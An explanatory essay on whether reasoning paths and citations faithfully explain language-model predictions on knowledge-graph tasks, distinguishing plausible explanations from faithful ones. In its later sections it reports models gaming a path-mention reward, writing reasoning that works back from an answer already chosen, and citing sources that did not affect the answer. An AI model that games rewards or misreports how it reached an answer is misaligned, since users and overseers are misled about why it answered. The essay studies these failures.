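# Reasoning paths and memorised knowledge as explanations of a fine-tuned language model's predictions

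## Two ways for a language model to predict a missing fact

A knowledge graph is a store of facts in which named relations join entities: people, films, companies, drugs, genes. A single fact in the graph is a triple, written (head entity, relation, tail entity). Yao, Mao and Luo (2019), in *KG-BERT*, give (Steve Jobs, founded, Apple Inc.) as an example. Search engines, recommendation systems and question-answering programs use such graphs, and the graphs have gaps. The actor may be there, and the film, but not the triple that joins them. Link prediction is the task of judging whether a triple missing from the graph is true. (Papers also call it knowledge graph completion or relation prediction.)

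A language model can predict a missing fact in two ways. A triple-only model receives only the candidate triple as text, so any other information it needs has to come from its weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. A path-reading model also receives a reasoning path, a chain of other triples that leads from the head entity to the tail entity. Zha, Chen and Yan (2021), in *Inductive Relation Prediction by BERT*, built a path-reading model called BERTRL and argued that the path makes its predictions explainable, because anyone who wonders why the model favoured an answer can look at the chain that earned the highest score. This argument does not distinguish what the model received from what it did with it, and a good deal of later research bears on that difference.

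### A question with a blank in it

Zha and colleagues work through an example from FB15k-237, a benchmark drawn from Freebase, a large graph of general facts. The question is (Chris, acts_in_film, ?), meaning which film the actor Chris appears in. They simplify the text and give only first names. A link prediction program puts each candidate film into the blank, scores each resulting triple, and sorts the candidates by score. BERTRL ranked *Jackie Brown* first.

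Hits@1 is the share of test questions for which the true triple ranks first. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average over the questions of one divided by the true triple's rank, so near misses earn partial credit. Suppose a model ranks the true triple first, second and fourth on three questions. Its Hits@1 is 1/3, or about 0.33, and its MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58.

For link prediction, Yao and colleagues instead reported Hits@10, the share of cases with the right entity in the top ten, and ranked that entity against nearly every other entity in the graph. Zha and colleagues ranked each true triple against only 50 false ones to save time, and they note that a full ranking would give lower numbers. Random guessing would earn a Hits@1 of about 0.02 on their version. The two papers' figures are therefore not directly comparable, and neither metric shows why a model ranked a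 film first.

The difficulty of the question depends on whether Chris appeared in the model's training data. Before language models, the dominant methods learned an embedding for each entity, a list of numbers based on the triples in which the entity appears. In TransE, for instance, the vector for the head plus the vector for the relation should be close to the vector for the tail for a true triple, so the score is −‖h + r − t‖. This works only for entities that have a vector, and an actor newly added to the graph has none until someone retrains the model. Researchers call a test transductive when every entity in it also occurred in training, and inductive when the test entities are all new.

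Teru, Denis and Hamilton (2019), in *Inductive Relation Prediction by Subgraph Reasoning*, illustrate the difference with basketball players. From a graph about LeBron, A. Davis and the Lakers, a program can learn the rule that if X is the spouse of Y, and Y lives in Z, then X lives in Z. The rule contains no names, so it can also be applied to a different graph, where it predicts that S. Curry, who was not in the training data, lives in California. Their practical motive is that real graphs keep growing, with new users and products on shopping sites and new molecules in biomedical databases.

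They also built the test sets that Zha and colleagues reuse, each a pair of graphs with relations in common and no shared entities. In the FB15k-237 pair, the training graph has 5,223 links among 1,594 entities, and the test graph has 2,404 links among 1,093 others. (Usage varies. *Relational Message Passing for Fully Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion* (2022) calls this setting "partially inductive" and keeps "fully inductive" for tests in which relations can be new as well.)

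### The two inputs

KG-BERT and BERTRL both start from BERT, a language model that is small by present standards. BERT was pre-trained on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia to guess masked words and to judge whether one sentence followed another. Fine-tuning continues training from the resulting weights on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task. For link prediction, the positive examples are triples already in the graph, and the negative examples are the same triples with the head or tail swapped for another entity. For example, (Steve Jobs, founded, Apple Inc.) is labelled 1, and the same triple with Apple Inc. replaced by a random entity is labelled 0.

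Yao and colleagues write the triple as a string of text made up of an opening marker, then the words for the head, the relation and the tail, with separators between them. BERT produces a vector C at the position of the opening marker, and one new layer of weights W converts C into a score, sigmoid(CWᵀ). The score is a pair of numbers, one for each of the two labels, that add up to 1.

BERTRL keeps the opening marker and the yes-or-no layer on top of it, but words the triple as a question and appends a path. Zha and colleagues illustrate the wording with a question about Franklin Roosevelt's place of work. For the film question, the two inputs look roughly like this:

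| Triple-only model (KG-BERT) | Path-reading model (BERTRL) |
|---|---|
| Chris / acts in film / Jackie Brown | Question: Chris acts in film what? Is the correct answer Jackie Brown? Context: Chris nominated for same award with Robert; Robert acts in film Jackie Brown |

The path comes from a search of the graph, which collects chains of up to three triples between the two entities. When preparing training examples, Zha and colleagues hide the triple being judged and look for other routes, because a chain could otherwise contain the answer. BERTRL scores each path separately and keeps the highest score, which was 0.95 here. In Zha and colleagues' plain-English translation of that path, Chris likely acts in *Jackie Brown* because Robert acts in it and shares an award nomination with Chris. This reason is only suggestive, since two actors who share a nomination may have made just one film together,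 or none.

The published KG-BERT could also use a description of each entity, about a sentence long, and did so on FB15k-237. Zha and colleagues gave both models only names, without descriptions, so that the path would be the only extra information either one had. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it means the KG-BERT they tested had less information than the version originally proposed for that dataset. With this setup, they describe KG-BERT as the special case of BERTRL in which the path is empty.

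### What BERTRL's authors claimed

Of KG-BERT, Zha and colleagues write: "Knowledge graph is memorized inside BERT and reasoning is implicit." BERTRL, on their account, retrieves knowledge from the graph at the moment of prediction and reasons over it explicitly, and this is what gives it both explainability and much higher accuracy. They mark five methods accordingly in a comparison table. These are the columns that bear on explanation, with a note on what each method works from:

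| Method | Works from | Reasons with graph context | Uses prior knowledge | Explainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuckER | Entity embeddings | No | No | No |
| RuleN | Written-out path rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| GraIL | Neural network over the surrounding subgraph | Yes | No | No |
| KG-BERT | Triple as text | No | Yes | No |
| BERTRL | Triple and path as text | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table marks GraIL, the model that Teru and colleagues built, as not explainable, even though it takes in the graph around the two entities at prediction time, which is the property that is supposed to make BERTRL explainable. The paper does not state its criterion, but the pattern suggests that a method counts as explainable if a person can read a single chain. RuleN and BERTRL allow this, whereas GraIL merges all the chains into one subgraph and scores the whole. If that is the criterion, "explainable" in this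 table means that the method produces something short and legible. The table does not show whether the model relied on that content to make its prediction.

RuleN and BERTRL also reach a positive prediction in different ways. A rule miner such as RuleN produces rules like this example from Zha and colleagues: if x is president of y, and z is the capital of y, then x works at z. Anyone can read the rule and see how the conclusion follows from it. BERTRL has no written rule. Its facts are explicit in the input, but about 110 million weights turn them into a score of 0.95, much as in KG-BERT. Zha and colleagues partly acknowledge this later, when they claim only "certain explainability" and describe BERTRL as implicitly memorising such rules during training.

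Their description of KG-BERT as having memorised the graph also needs qualifying, because it fits the transductive setting much better than the inductive one. Every head-to-head result between the two models in the paper comes from the inductive setting, where the fine-tuned weights cannot hold the test graph because none of its entities appeared in the fine-tuning data. A triple-only model must rely on what BERT learned about those names from books and Wikipedia, plus general patterns from fine-tuning about which sorts of entity go with which relations.

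### Somebody has to check the answer

This matters little for a film credit, but it matters more in drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing drugs, where a prediction suggests where to direct laboratory or clinical effort. In *K-Paths*, Abdullahi, Murtaza and colleagues (2025) asked a Llama 3.1 model what effect vincristine, a cancer drug, might have on muscle cancer. The model answered from its own knowledge that the drug was not indicated. When the prompt included paths from a biomedical graph, it answered "disease modifying", the label in the reference data. One path ran from vincristine to kidney cancer, which the drug treats, and then to muscle cancer, which the graph lists as resembling kidney cancer. Another went through TP53, a gene that vincristine downregulates and that the graph associates with muscle cancer.

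A pharmacologist who receives only the answer "disease modifying" can either believe it or start a literature search from scratch. The paths provide specific claims to check, such as whether vincristine treats kidney cancer and whether the two cancers are similar in a way that matters for treatment. This is useful regardless of what happened inside the model. But the method supplies up to ten paths per question, and the changed answer does not show which of them caused the change.

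Perdomo-Quinteiro, Guney and Belmonte-Hernández (2026), in *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks*, suggest that researchers can discard a candidate, such as capecitabine for Duchenne muscular dystrophy (DMD), when its best path makes no biological sense. This is sensible advice if the path influenced the candidate's score. Otherwise, researchers may discard a good candidate because of a poor explanation.

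Some evidence suggests that paths help people judge predictions. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot in which twelve clinicians, clinical researchers and pharmacists assessed 16 predictions from a graph neural network. Their accuracy was 46% higher and their confidence 49% higher when they saw paths as explanations. However, 12 of the 16 predictions were correct, so the paths would also have raised accuracy if they had only made people more likely to agree.

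### The same contrast in larger models

Models far larger than BERT, often used without fine-tuning, can now also answer from either supplied facts or memory. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) questioned six of these models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some conditions the prompt contained triples from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and in others it contained a note that no facts were available. Without supplied facts, a model must rely on parametric recall, which means answering from knowledge stored in its weights. One version of the instructions told the models to use only the supplied facts, and another let them add what they knew.

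In *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) instead trained the facts of a film graph into small add-on sets of weights, one per film, so that they could ask the model questions without including triples in the prompt. They did this because facts in the prompt add computation to every query and expose the data wherever the model runs. In drug repurposing, *DrugReason* (2026) combines a graph with a language model's own knowledge, because a graph contains only the links somebody has recorded, while a language model on its own may invent facts.

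When a model has access to both a reasoning path and memorised knowledge, a correct answer alone doesn't show which one it used. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about question answering, and it also applies to BERTRL's film example. BERT's training text included English Wikipedia, so BERT may well have been trained on the cast of *Jackie Brown* before it was given a path through Robert.

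## How a path-reading model scores a prediction and names its reason

BERTRL gave *Jackie Brown* a score of 0.95 and identified the path through Robert as the reason. Whether that path explains the score depends on how the program calculated it.

### From candidate to score

Write h for the head entity, r for the relation and t for the tail. To score a candidate triple (h, r, t), the program that Zha and colleagues built goes through four steps:

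1. It searches the graph for chains of up to three triples that lead from h to t, leaving out the triple (h, r, t) itself.
2. It turns each chain into a separate text, made up of the question, the proposed answer, and that one chain as context.
3. BERT reads each text on its own and produces a probability, p(y = 1 | h, r, t, path), that the triple is true.
4. The program keeps the highest of these probabilities as the triple's score.

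In symbols:

score(h, r, t) = max over paths of p(y = 1 | h, r, t, path)

The highest-scoring path becomes the explanation. Suppose Chris has three candidate films. The 0.95 score and its path come from the paper, while Film A, Film B and the other paths and scores are made up for illustration.

| Candidate | Path given as context | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Jackie Brown | Chris nominated for same award with Robert; Robert acts in film Jackie Brown | 0.95 |
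| Jackie Brown | Chris speaks English; English is the language of Jackie Brown | 0.40 |
| Film A | Chris nominated for same award with Robert; Robert acts in film Film A | 0.88 |
| Film A | Chris speaks English; English is the language of Film A | 0.35 |
| Film B | None within three steps | Minimum |

*Jackie Brown* ranks first with a score of 0.95, Film A is second with 0.88, and Film B is last. The two paths about the English language don't affect the ranking.

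Because BERTRL takes the maximum, a candidate's score is that of its best path, and other supporting paths add nothing to it. If a film had three independent paths at 0.60 each, one could argue that the chance of all three being wrong is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064, and give the film 0.936. BERTRL would give it 0.60 and rank it below a film with a single path at 0.65. Taking the maximum also favours entities with many connections, because an extra path can raise a candidate's score but never lower it. Zha and colleagues leave a more sophisticated way of combining the scores to future work.

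Film B gets the minimum score whatever BERT may have learned about it from Wikipedia. This part of the ranking depends on the graph by construction, but only on whether a path exists, not on what the path contains. Giving the minimum score to candidates without a path may also help BERTRL in the tests. Zha and colleagues drew the 50 false candidates for each test question at random, and a random entity may well have no path to Chris. BERTRL can rank such a candidate last without reading anything, while KG-BERT has to judge every candidate from its name. The paper does not report how many false candidates had no path.

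### What the model learns from

For each true triple in the training graph, Zha and colleagues made ten false ones by swapping the head or the tail. The replacements came from entities within a few steps of both the original head and tail, so the false triples are not absurd. They also left out training examples with no path, so that BERT cannot learn to treat the presence of a path as a sign that a triple is true.

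The number of paths between two entities can grow exponentially with the length allowed, so the program samples at most three per triple for training, taking shorter ones first. Each path becomes its own training example and gets the triple's label. If Chris acts in *Jackie Brown*, the text with the path through Robert and the text with the path about the English language are both labelled 1. Machine-learning researchers call this a multi-instance problem because the label belongs to a bag of items and nobody has marked which item justifies it.

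Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −log p if the triple is true and −log(1 − p) if it is false. When p is 0.95, the loss is about 0.05 for a true triple and about 3.0 for a false one. Zha and colleagues expected BERT to learn many false associations from the irrelevant paths, and were surprised that it could handle these paths.

This loss rewards the model only for predicting the right label, not for preferring a good reason to a bad one. All the paths of a given triple share the same label and the same two entity names, so BERT can lower its loss by learning which relations tend to go together or which names do. The inductive test excludes only the names seen in fine-tuning.

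### Why one path at a time

Zha and colleagues tried three ways of putting the graph into BERT's input. An edge list writes out the triples of the surrounding subgraph one after another. Combined paths put all the chains between the two entities into a single text. Separate paths, the design they kept, give each chain its own text. These are the Hits@1 figures on the inductive version of FB15k-237, for training graphs of three sizes:

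| Training graph | Separate paths | Combined paths | Edge list |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 triples | 0.441 | 0.351 | 0.361 |
| About 2,000 triples | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.398 |
| All 5,223 triples | 0.541 | 0.505 | 0.463 |

They had expected combined paths to do best, since a model given all the paths at once can weigh them against each other. Their explanation is that BERT handles complicated input poorly when it has few training examples, and that one path is probably enough for most facts in these benchmarks.

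Some of the smaller gaps may be noise. On the full training graph, a variant that used 5 randomly chosen separate paths per triple scored 0.532 and one that used 10 scored 0.500, with no obvious reason for ten paths to do worse than either five or all of them. Still, separate paths beat combined paths at all three sizes.

Reading the paths separately also made it much easier to name a reason, because each path has its own score and the program only has to look up the highest. When BERT reads five paths together, it gives the whole text a single score. To find out which path mattered, someone would have to remove each in turn and run the model again, and even that could mislead if either of two paths was enough to support the same conclusion.

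### What the winning score leaves open

The only path in the text BERT scored was the one through Robert, so no other path can have contributed to the 0.95. This is an advantage over GraIL, which merges the paths into one subgraph before scoring, so its score can't be traced to a single path in this way.

But the text also included the question, which contained the names Chris and *Jackie Brown*. BERT may have combined the award nomination with Robert's role, or it may equally have associated the two names and made little use of the rest, and the score would be 0.95 in both cases.

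The invented row for Film A shows why the names are hard to ignore. Its best path differs from the winning one only in the film's title. If the graph lists several films for Robert, each has this path to Chris, and a written rule such as "people act in the films of their fellow nominees" would give them all the same score. Any difference between 0.95 and 0.88 would have to come from the titles, and the displayed path would not show this. The path could still be part of BERTRL's reason, because it could have raised all of Robert's films above the others, with the titles deciding the order among them.

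The relevant property is reliance, meaning how much the output would change if the path or its content were different. Zha and colleagues presented the *Jackie Brown* case and asked human judges whether a sample of paths made sense, but they did not test reliance for individual predictions.

### Filtering the paths and grouping the reasons

*Multi-Aspect Explainable Inductive Relation Prediction by Sentence Transformer* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the maximum over paths but scores each path differently. Its system, KRST, uses a sentence transformer, a language model that turns a whole text into a single vector. KRST encodes the triple and the path separately and scores the path by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. A path scores well when its text resembles the text of the triple.

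A path can resemble a triple without supporting it, as their own example shows. For the triple (Sarah, profession, actor), the graph contains this chain: Sarah's gender is female, Kathryn's gender is female, and Kathryn's profession is actor. The same relations lead through Alyson to "director", so the chain doesn't help identify Sarah's profession. Yet Su and colleagues warn that language models tend to favour such paths because they are short and repeat words from the triple. Training on the true triple then strengthens this preference, and BERTRL doesn't filter out these paths.

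KRST can drop such paths before training. One of its filters, called confidence, calculates what share of the chains that follow a given sequence of relations from the head entity end at the proposed tail. If 1,000 chains led from Sarah through a shared gender to somebody's profession, and 4 of them ended at "actor" (invented figures), the confidence would be 0.004, just under the cut-off of 0.005.

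The confidence filter made little difference to KRST's accuracy on new entities. On inductive FB15k-237, KRST's Hits@1 was 0.600 with the filter and 0.602 without it, while BERTRL's was 0.541. On NELL-995, a graph of facts that a program collected from the web, the filter raised KRST's Hits@1 from 0.633 to 0.649, but BERTRL's was 0.715. Filtering might still improve the explanations, which these figures do not measure.

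KRST can also give more than one reason for a prediction. Because every path has its own vector, a standard clustering algorithm can group similar paths. For the triple (Atlantic City, film genre, drama), one group concerns Netflix's catalogue, another similar films, and another award nominations. A reader can then check several lines of argument, which helps when no single path is decisive.

Su and colleagues rescale the scores within each set of paths so that the best path gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which means that a path scoring 1 may still be a poor reason. For (California, contains, Carlsbad), the path scoring 1 is excellent: California contains San Diego County, which contains Carlsbad. For the claim that the actor Kelsey Grammer speaks English, the path scoring 1 runs through Catholicism to Brittany Snow, another actor, who has dubbed a part in English. A path through *The Simpsons*,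 an English-language programme, got 0.774.

Su and colleagues also add an empty path to each set for comparison, and in their examples it ranks last. This shows that some text resembles the triple more than no text does. The rest of their evidence for the explanations consists of individual cases.

### Starting from a question

BERTRL and KRST start with a candidate answer and look for paths to it. A question such as "Who is the child of Alice?" comes with no candidate, so a program has to find the answer and the path together.

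Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, split this work into stages. In their system, RoG, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters first writes a plan, which is a sequence of relations without entities, such as "married to, then father of". A search program follows the plan through Freebase and might return the path from Alice to Bob, her husband, to Charlie, his son. The model then reads all the returned paths and writes an answer with an explanation. Luo and colleagues trained the model to plan using the shortest chains between the entities in training questions and the known answers.

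RoG's model generates its explanation as text rather than selecting the path with the highest score. For example, when asked what type of government the country with the Northern District has, it wrote that the district is part of Israel and that Israel has a parliamentary system. Both steps are in the graph, where anyone can check them.

In another case, the question asks for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series, and the search returned two paths. Both go through the St. Louis Cardinals and follow the same relations. One ends at Busch Stadium and the other at Roger Dean Stadium. The model chose Busch Stadium, the reference answer, and explained the choice by restating the path to it. But the other path supports Roger Dean Stadium equally well, so the choice depended on something the explanation leaves out, perhaps what the model had learned about the two stadiums in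 pre-training.

Luo and colleagues call RoG's reasoning faithful and measure this by counting how many of the correct answers the retrieved paths reach. This count is a useful check on the plans and the search, but it does not measure whether the model's answer depended on the paths.

RoG's model writes its plans freely, so it can also propose a sequence of relations that no path in the graph follows. Graph-constrained decoding prevents this by limiting what the model can write at each token, which is a word or a piece of one. According to *Explore-on-Graph* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) stores the graph's paths in a trie, a tree whose branches spell out the permitted sequences, and uses it to guide a small specialised model. A related method, Decoding on Graphs, blocks every token that would not continue a chain of real, connected triples.

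The resulting path exists in the graph, so the model has not invented it, but it may still be a poor reason for the answer. Yan and colleagues, who developed a rival system, print the output of *Graph-constrained Reasoning* for a question about which country imports from Japan and has the ISO number 736. The reference answer is Sudan. One path reached Sudan through the English language, which the graph lists as spoken in both Japan and Sudan. Others reached Tuvalu through parliamentary government and Canada through the 1936 Olympics. The final answer was Tanzania. Yan and colleagues chose this example because it failed, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen, but it shows that a path can exist in the graph and still be irrelevant to the question.

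### Choosing the paths before the model reads them

A large graph can contain far more paths than a prompt can hold, so K-Paths, the method that Abdullahi and colleagues applied to vincristine, selects paths with a fixed procedure. It starts from Hetionet, a biomedical graph with 33,765 entities and about 1.7 million links, and adds the drug interactions in the training data. A classic shortest-path algorithm then lists paths of up to three steps, and a filter removes any path that repeats the relations of one already on the list. Without the filter, ten paths might all have led from the drug to a gene it binds, and from that gene to the disease associated with it.

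The language model reads the surviving paths together as plain sentences, and the same paths serve as the rationale for its prediction. No path has its own score. The prompt also tells the model to draw on its medical expertise, so it may answer from memory even if it follows its instructions perfectly.

K-Paths handles missing paths differently from BERTRL. If the graph contains only one of the two drugs, K-Paths gives the model that drug's immediate neighbours instead of a path between the two. This happened for more than a quarter of the drug pairs in DDInter, a dataset on the severity of drug interactions.

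*PathMind* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed procedure with a trained one. It takes the part of the graph within three steps of the question's entities. A graph neural network, which builds a vector for each entity from those of its neighbours, then gives every entity a priority between 0 and 1. The idea comes from A*, a route-finding algorithm that adds the distance already covered to an estimate of the distance left. PathMind keeps the three best entities in each round and runs two or four rounds, depending on the dataset. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters reads the resulting paths and writes the answer.

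Liu and colleagues describe the selected paths as important. Their training objective pushes an entity's priority towards 1 if it is a correct answer and towards 0 otherwise, so an important path is one that leads towards an entity the graph network already rates as a likely answer. The graph network may do much of the prediction before the language model reads anything, and the displayed path does not explain why the graph network rated that entity highly.

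Liu and colleagues illustrate PathMind's reasoning with three worked cases, including one failure, which is unusual in this literature. They attribute the model's wrong answer to a missing path that would have linked the politician Dennis Daugaard to South Dakota. This explanation implies that the model's answer depends on that path. They could have tested this by adding the path and asking the question again, but they do not report doing so.

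### Rewarding a model for mentioning the path

Explore-on-Graph, from February 2026, gives the model a set of triples along with the question, and the model searches them in its own written reasoning. Yan and colleagues first fine-tuned small open models on reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes six responses to each question and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

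At first the reward depends only on the answers. A later stage adds a reward for the path:

R_path = (reference triples whose three parts all appear in the reasoning) / (all reference triples)

The total reward is the answer reward plus α × R_path, where α sets the weight of the path reward. If the reference path has two triples and the reasoning contains the head, relation and tail of only one, R_path is 0.5. Plain string matching does not check whether the three parts appear in the same sentence, or whether the model used the triple or rejected it. A model can therefore get the full path reward by mentioning the right facts, even if it reached its answer in some other way.

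The demonstrations add a further difficulty, because the prompt Gemini was given to write them contained the correct answer and required the reasoning to arrive at it. This seems to have affected the model's response to the question about Japan's trading partner. The triples supplied did not include any ISO number. After tracing a trade link from Japan to Sudan through an unnamed node, the model wrote, "My reasoning must lead to Sudan." The answer was right, but the written reasoning looks like a search for a route to an answer already chosen. The model's own prompt let it add knowledge where the graph fell short, so Sudan may have come from the weights.

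Yan and colleagues tested the path reward by training the model without it. Hits@1 fell from 92.8% to 90.2% on WebQSP, a set of fairly simple Freebase questions, and from 82.6% to 81.5% on CWQ, a harder set that often needs several steps. The reasoning also grew longer, and GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, rated it less relevant. These results concern how to train the model and how its reasoning reads, and they don't include a test of whether changing the triples on a path changes the answer accordingly.

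### When the authors changed the paths

The papers on RoG, PathMind and K-Paths report how accuracy changed when the model received different paths or none. The table gives F1 scores in per cent. For RoG and PathMind, F1 balances the share of returned answers that are correct against the share of correct answers that the model returned. For K-Paths, F1 is an average over the possible labels, so its row is not comparable with the others.

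| Method | Test data | Chosen paths | Random paths | No paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | WebQSP | 70.8 | 35.2 | 49.7 |
| RoG | CWQ | 56.2 | 37.6 | 33.8 |
| PathMind | WebQSP | 72.8 | 10.4 | Not reported |
| PathMind | CWQ | 61.4 | 7.9 | Not reported |
| K-Paths, 8B model without fine-tuning | Drug repurposing | 64.4 | Not reported | 51.9 |

The drops are large, so it is very unlikely that these models ignore their paths altogether. Random plans did worse than no plans on WebQSP but slightly better on CWQ, so Luo and colleagues' conclusion that random plans are worse holds only on WebQSP.

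An average score does not show whether a particular answer depended on its path. RoG still had an F1 of nearly 50 on WebQSP without paths, so it must have answered many of the questions from memory, and a path printed beside one of those answers may have been unnecessary. Removing paths is also a confounded test in question answering, because a useful path normally ends at the answer, so the answer's name disappears from the prompt too. The model may have lost a chain of reasoning, or only a short list of names to choose from. BERTRL avoids this problem because the candidate's name is in the question whether or not there is a path.

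K-Paths' most dramatic result has a similar weakness. On DrugBank, where the task is to name one of 86 kinds of drug interaction, the paths raised the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 from 0.65 to 40.5. Abdullahi and colleagues did not list the 86 options in the prompt, and they counted any response they could not match to a label as the most common label. The paths can include known interactions from the training data, which use the same labels. Some of the gain may therefore come from showing the model how the labels are worded.

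They also fine-tuned the model, once with paths and once with dictionary-style definitions of the drugs and diseases. Definitions had been almost useless before fine-tuning, but afterwards the model reached an F1 of 79.9 on drug repurposing with definitions and 76.7 with paths.

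## What a path must do to count as an explanation

A path can serve as an explanation in several senses. People may be able to read it, find it convincing, look up its facts, or learn from it what affected the model's score. A path can meet some of these criteria without meeting others, so each needs its own name and test.

| Property | Meaning | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A person can follow the path's words | Ask readers to restate it |
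| Plausible | People find the path convincing | Ask people whether it makes sense |
| Faithful | The path correctly reports what produced the model's output | Test the model |
| Traceable | A reader can look up the supporting facts in an identified source, whether or not the model relied on them | Look them up |

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticise many papers for confusing plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and assumes the program actually used that reason. A plausible but unfaithful reason may then be the worst case, because the judge acts on it with misplaced confidence.

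Attribution is a stricter requirement than traceability. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) count a statement s as attributable to a source P if a typical reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". The source can be part of a knowledge graph, and the reader may do some reasoning. For example, a paragraph that gives George Harrison's birth date and the release date of his first solo album supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out.

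Both triples in the *Jackie Brown* path pass this test because Freebase contains them. The prediction that Chris acts in the film fails, since nobody would say he does "according to" a shared award nomination and Robert's film credit. The prediction is traceable only in the looser sense that a reader can look up the facts offered to support it. RoG's answer about Israel's parliamentary system passes in full.

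Authors also use "faithful" for properties that don't concern what produced a particular score. Luo and colleagues call RoG's plans faithful, meaning that the plans follow relations in the graph, which makes the resulting paths traceable. *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (2026) uses the word for agreement with what a knowledge base logically implies. A model falls short of this if its scores don't separate facts that contradict the knowledge base from facts that are merely unproven.

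### A real source that the model may not have used

Research on citations shows that an answer can be traceable to a source that does not faithfully explain it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied a language model that receives text passages with each question and cites them in its answer. They call a citation faithful if the passage was in the input, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A model that has memorised the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" and then cite a supporting passage that had no effect on the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the causal effect of cited documents as a critical but unverified assumption.

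Wallat and colleagues added short phrases from the model's answers to passages it had not cited. When the model had judged a passage relevant, it cited the altered version in 57% of cases. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model and better controls. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer and cited the summary. This happened with 52 of 371 claims (14%) on one set of questions and with 3% to 15% on three others. Three models further trained with rewards for correct answers did no better overall.

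These experiments show that a few matching words can redirect a citation. They don't prove that the model answered without using the original passage, because it may have used the Ledger article and then cited the wrong source. Either way, the citation is poor evidence of where the answer came from.

### Why human ratings measure plausibility

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful. Anyone who knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation, and anyone who doesn't know has nothing to compare it with. They propose five guidelines for researchers:

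- Say whether an evaluation concerns plausibility or faithfulness.
- Do not measure faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is.
- Do not measure it against human-provided correct answers either, because a method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones.
- Treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to test.
- Do not infer faithfulness from better performance by the people who use the system.

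To justify the last guideline, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights never show what the model used. Similarly, clinicians and pharmacists in the pilot judged drug predictions more accurately with paths, which suggests that the paths were useful but can't show that the graph network relied on them.

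People can still take part in a test of faithfulness if the researcher compares their answers with the model's behaviour. In forward simulation, for example, participants see the input and the explanation and try to predict the model's output. However, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rely on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

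Zha and colleagues based their claim of "strong explainability" on a human rating. They drew 100 test triples at random from FB15k-237 and asked annotators to check the path that BERTRL had scored highest for each. The annotators found that 84% of the paths made sense.

The 84% that annotators gave BERTRL's paths measures plausibility, because they judged the paths without observing how BERT used them. They could have given the same score to a program that scored candidates by name alone and then printed the most plausible path it could find.

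The figure is also hard to interpret as a measure of plausibility. With 100 paths, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 76% to 90%. Zha and colleagues don't report the number of annotators or the wording of the question. They also don't report a rating for other paths between the same entities, so readers can't tell how a randomly chosen path would have been rated. The test triples are all true, so the annotators did not see the paths behind BERTRL's mistakes. On the inductive version of the dataset, BERTRL failed to rank the true triple first for 46% of the questions.

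People may judge a path to be better just because they already know that its triple is true. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) warn that people's prior beliefs distort how they evaluate explanations. When the researchers controlled for this in two kinds of experiment, they reached different conclusions about which explanation method performed best.

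Annotators gave paths much lower ratings in *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2021). They labelled each path reasonable (1 point), partially reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0). The study found that more than 60% of the paths from existing path-searching models were unreasonable, and the best of these models averaged about 0.34. A program that always chose the highest-rated path available would have averaged only 0.63. The study used different relations and did not include BERTRL, so its figures don't refute the 84%, but that figure might well have been lower if annotators had been asked a stricter question.

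One tested path links the film *Veer-Zaara* to its producer, Aditya Chopra, and then to his spouse, Rani Mukherjee, as a reason to think she is in the cast. It scored 0, and a shared award nomination is not obviously a stronger reason. The ratings were also uneven. The path "occupation: guitarist; guitarists use guitars" scored 1 as a reason to think that Sheryl Crow plays the guitar, but 0.5 for Carly Simon.

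*KGExplainer* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains models that score triples from embeddings. It removes nearby entities one at a time, retrains the embeddings on that part of the graph, and keeps the entities whose removal changes the score most. In a survey covering 20 predicted family relationships, respondents saw explanations from KGExplainer and three other methods, without the methods' names. They were asked to pick "the best explanation of Why the model predicts this relationship", a question that sounds closer to faithfulness. They chose KGExplainer's in 65 of 78 responses (83.3%).

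Although the question mentions the model, the respondents could not observe it. They saw a predicted link and four small diagrams, so they could only choose the diagram that seemed most convincing. The result is a share of votes among four explanations, so it measures something different from BERTRL's 84%, although the two look similar. A mediocre explanation can get the most votes if the others are worse.

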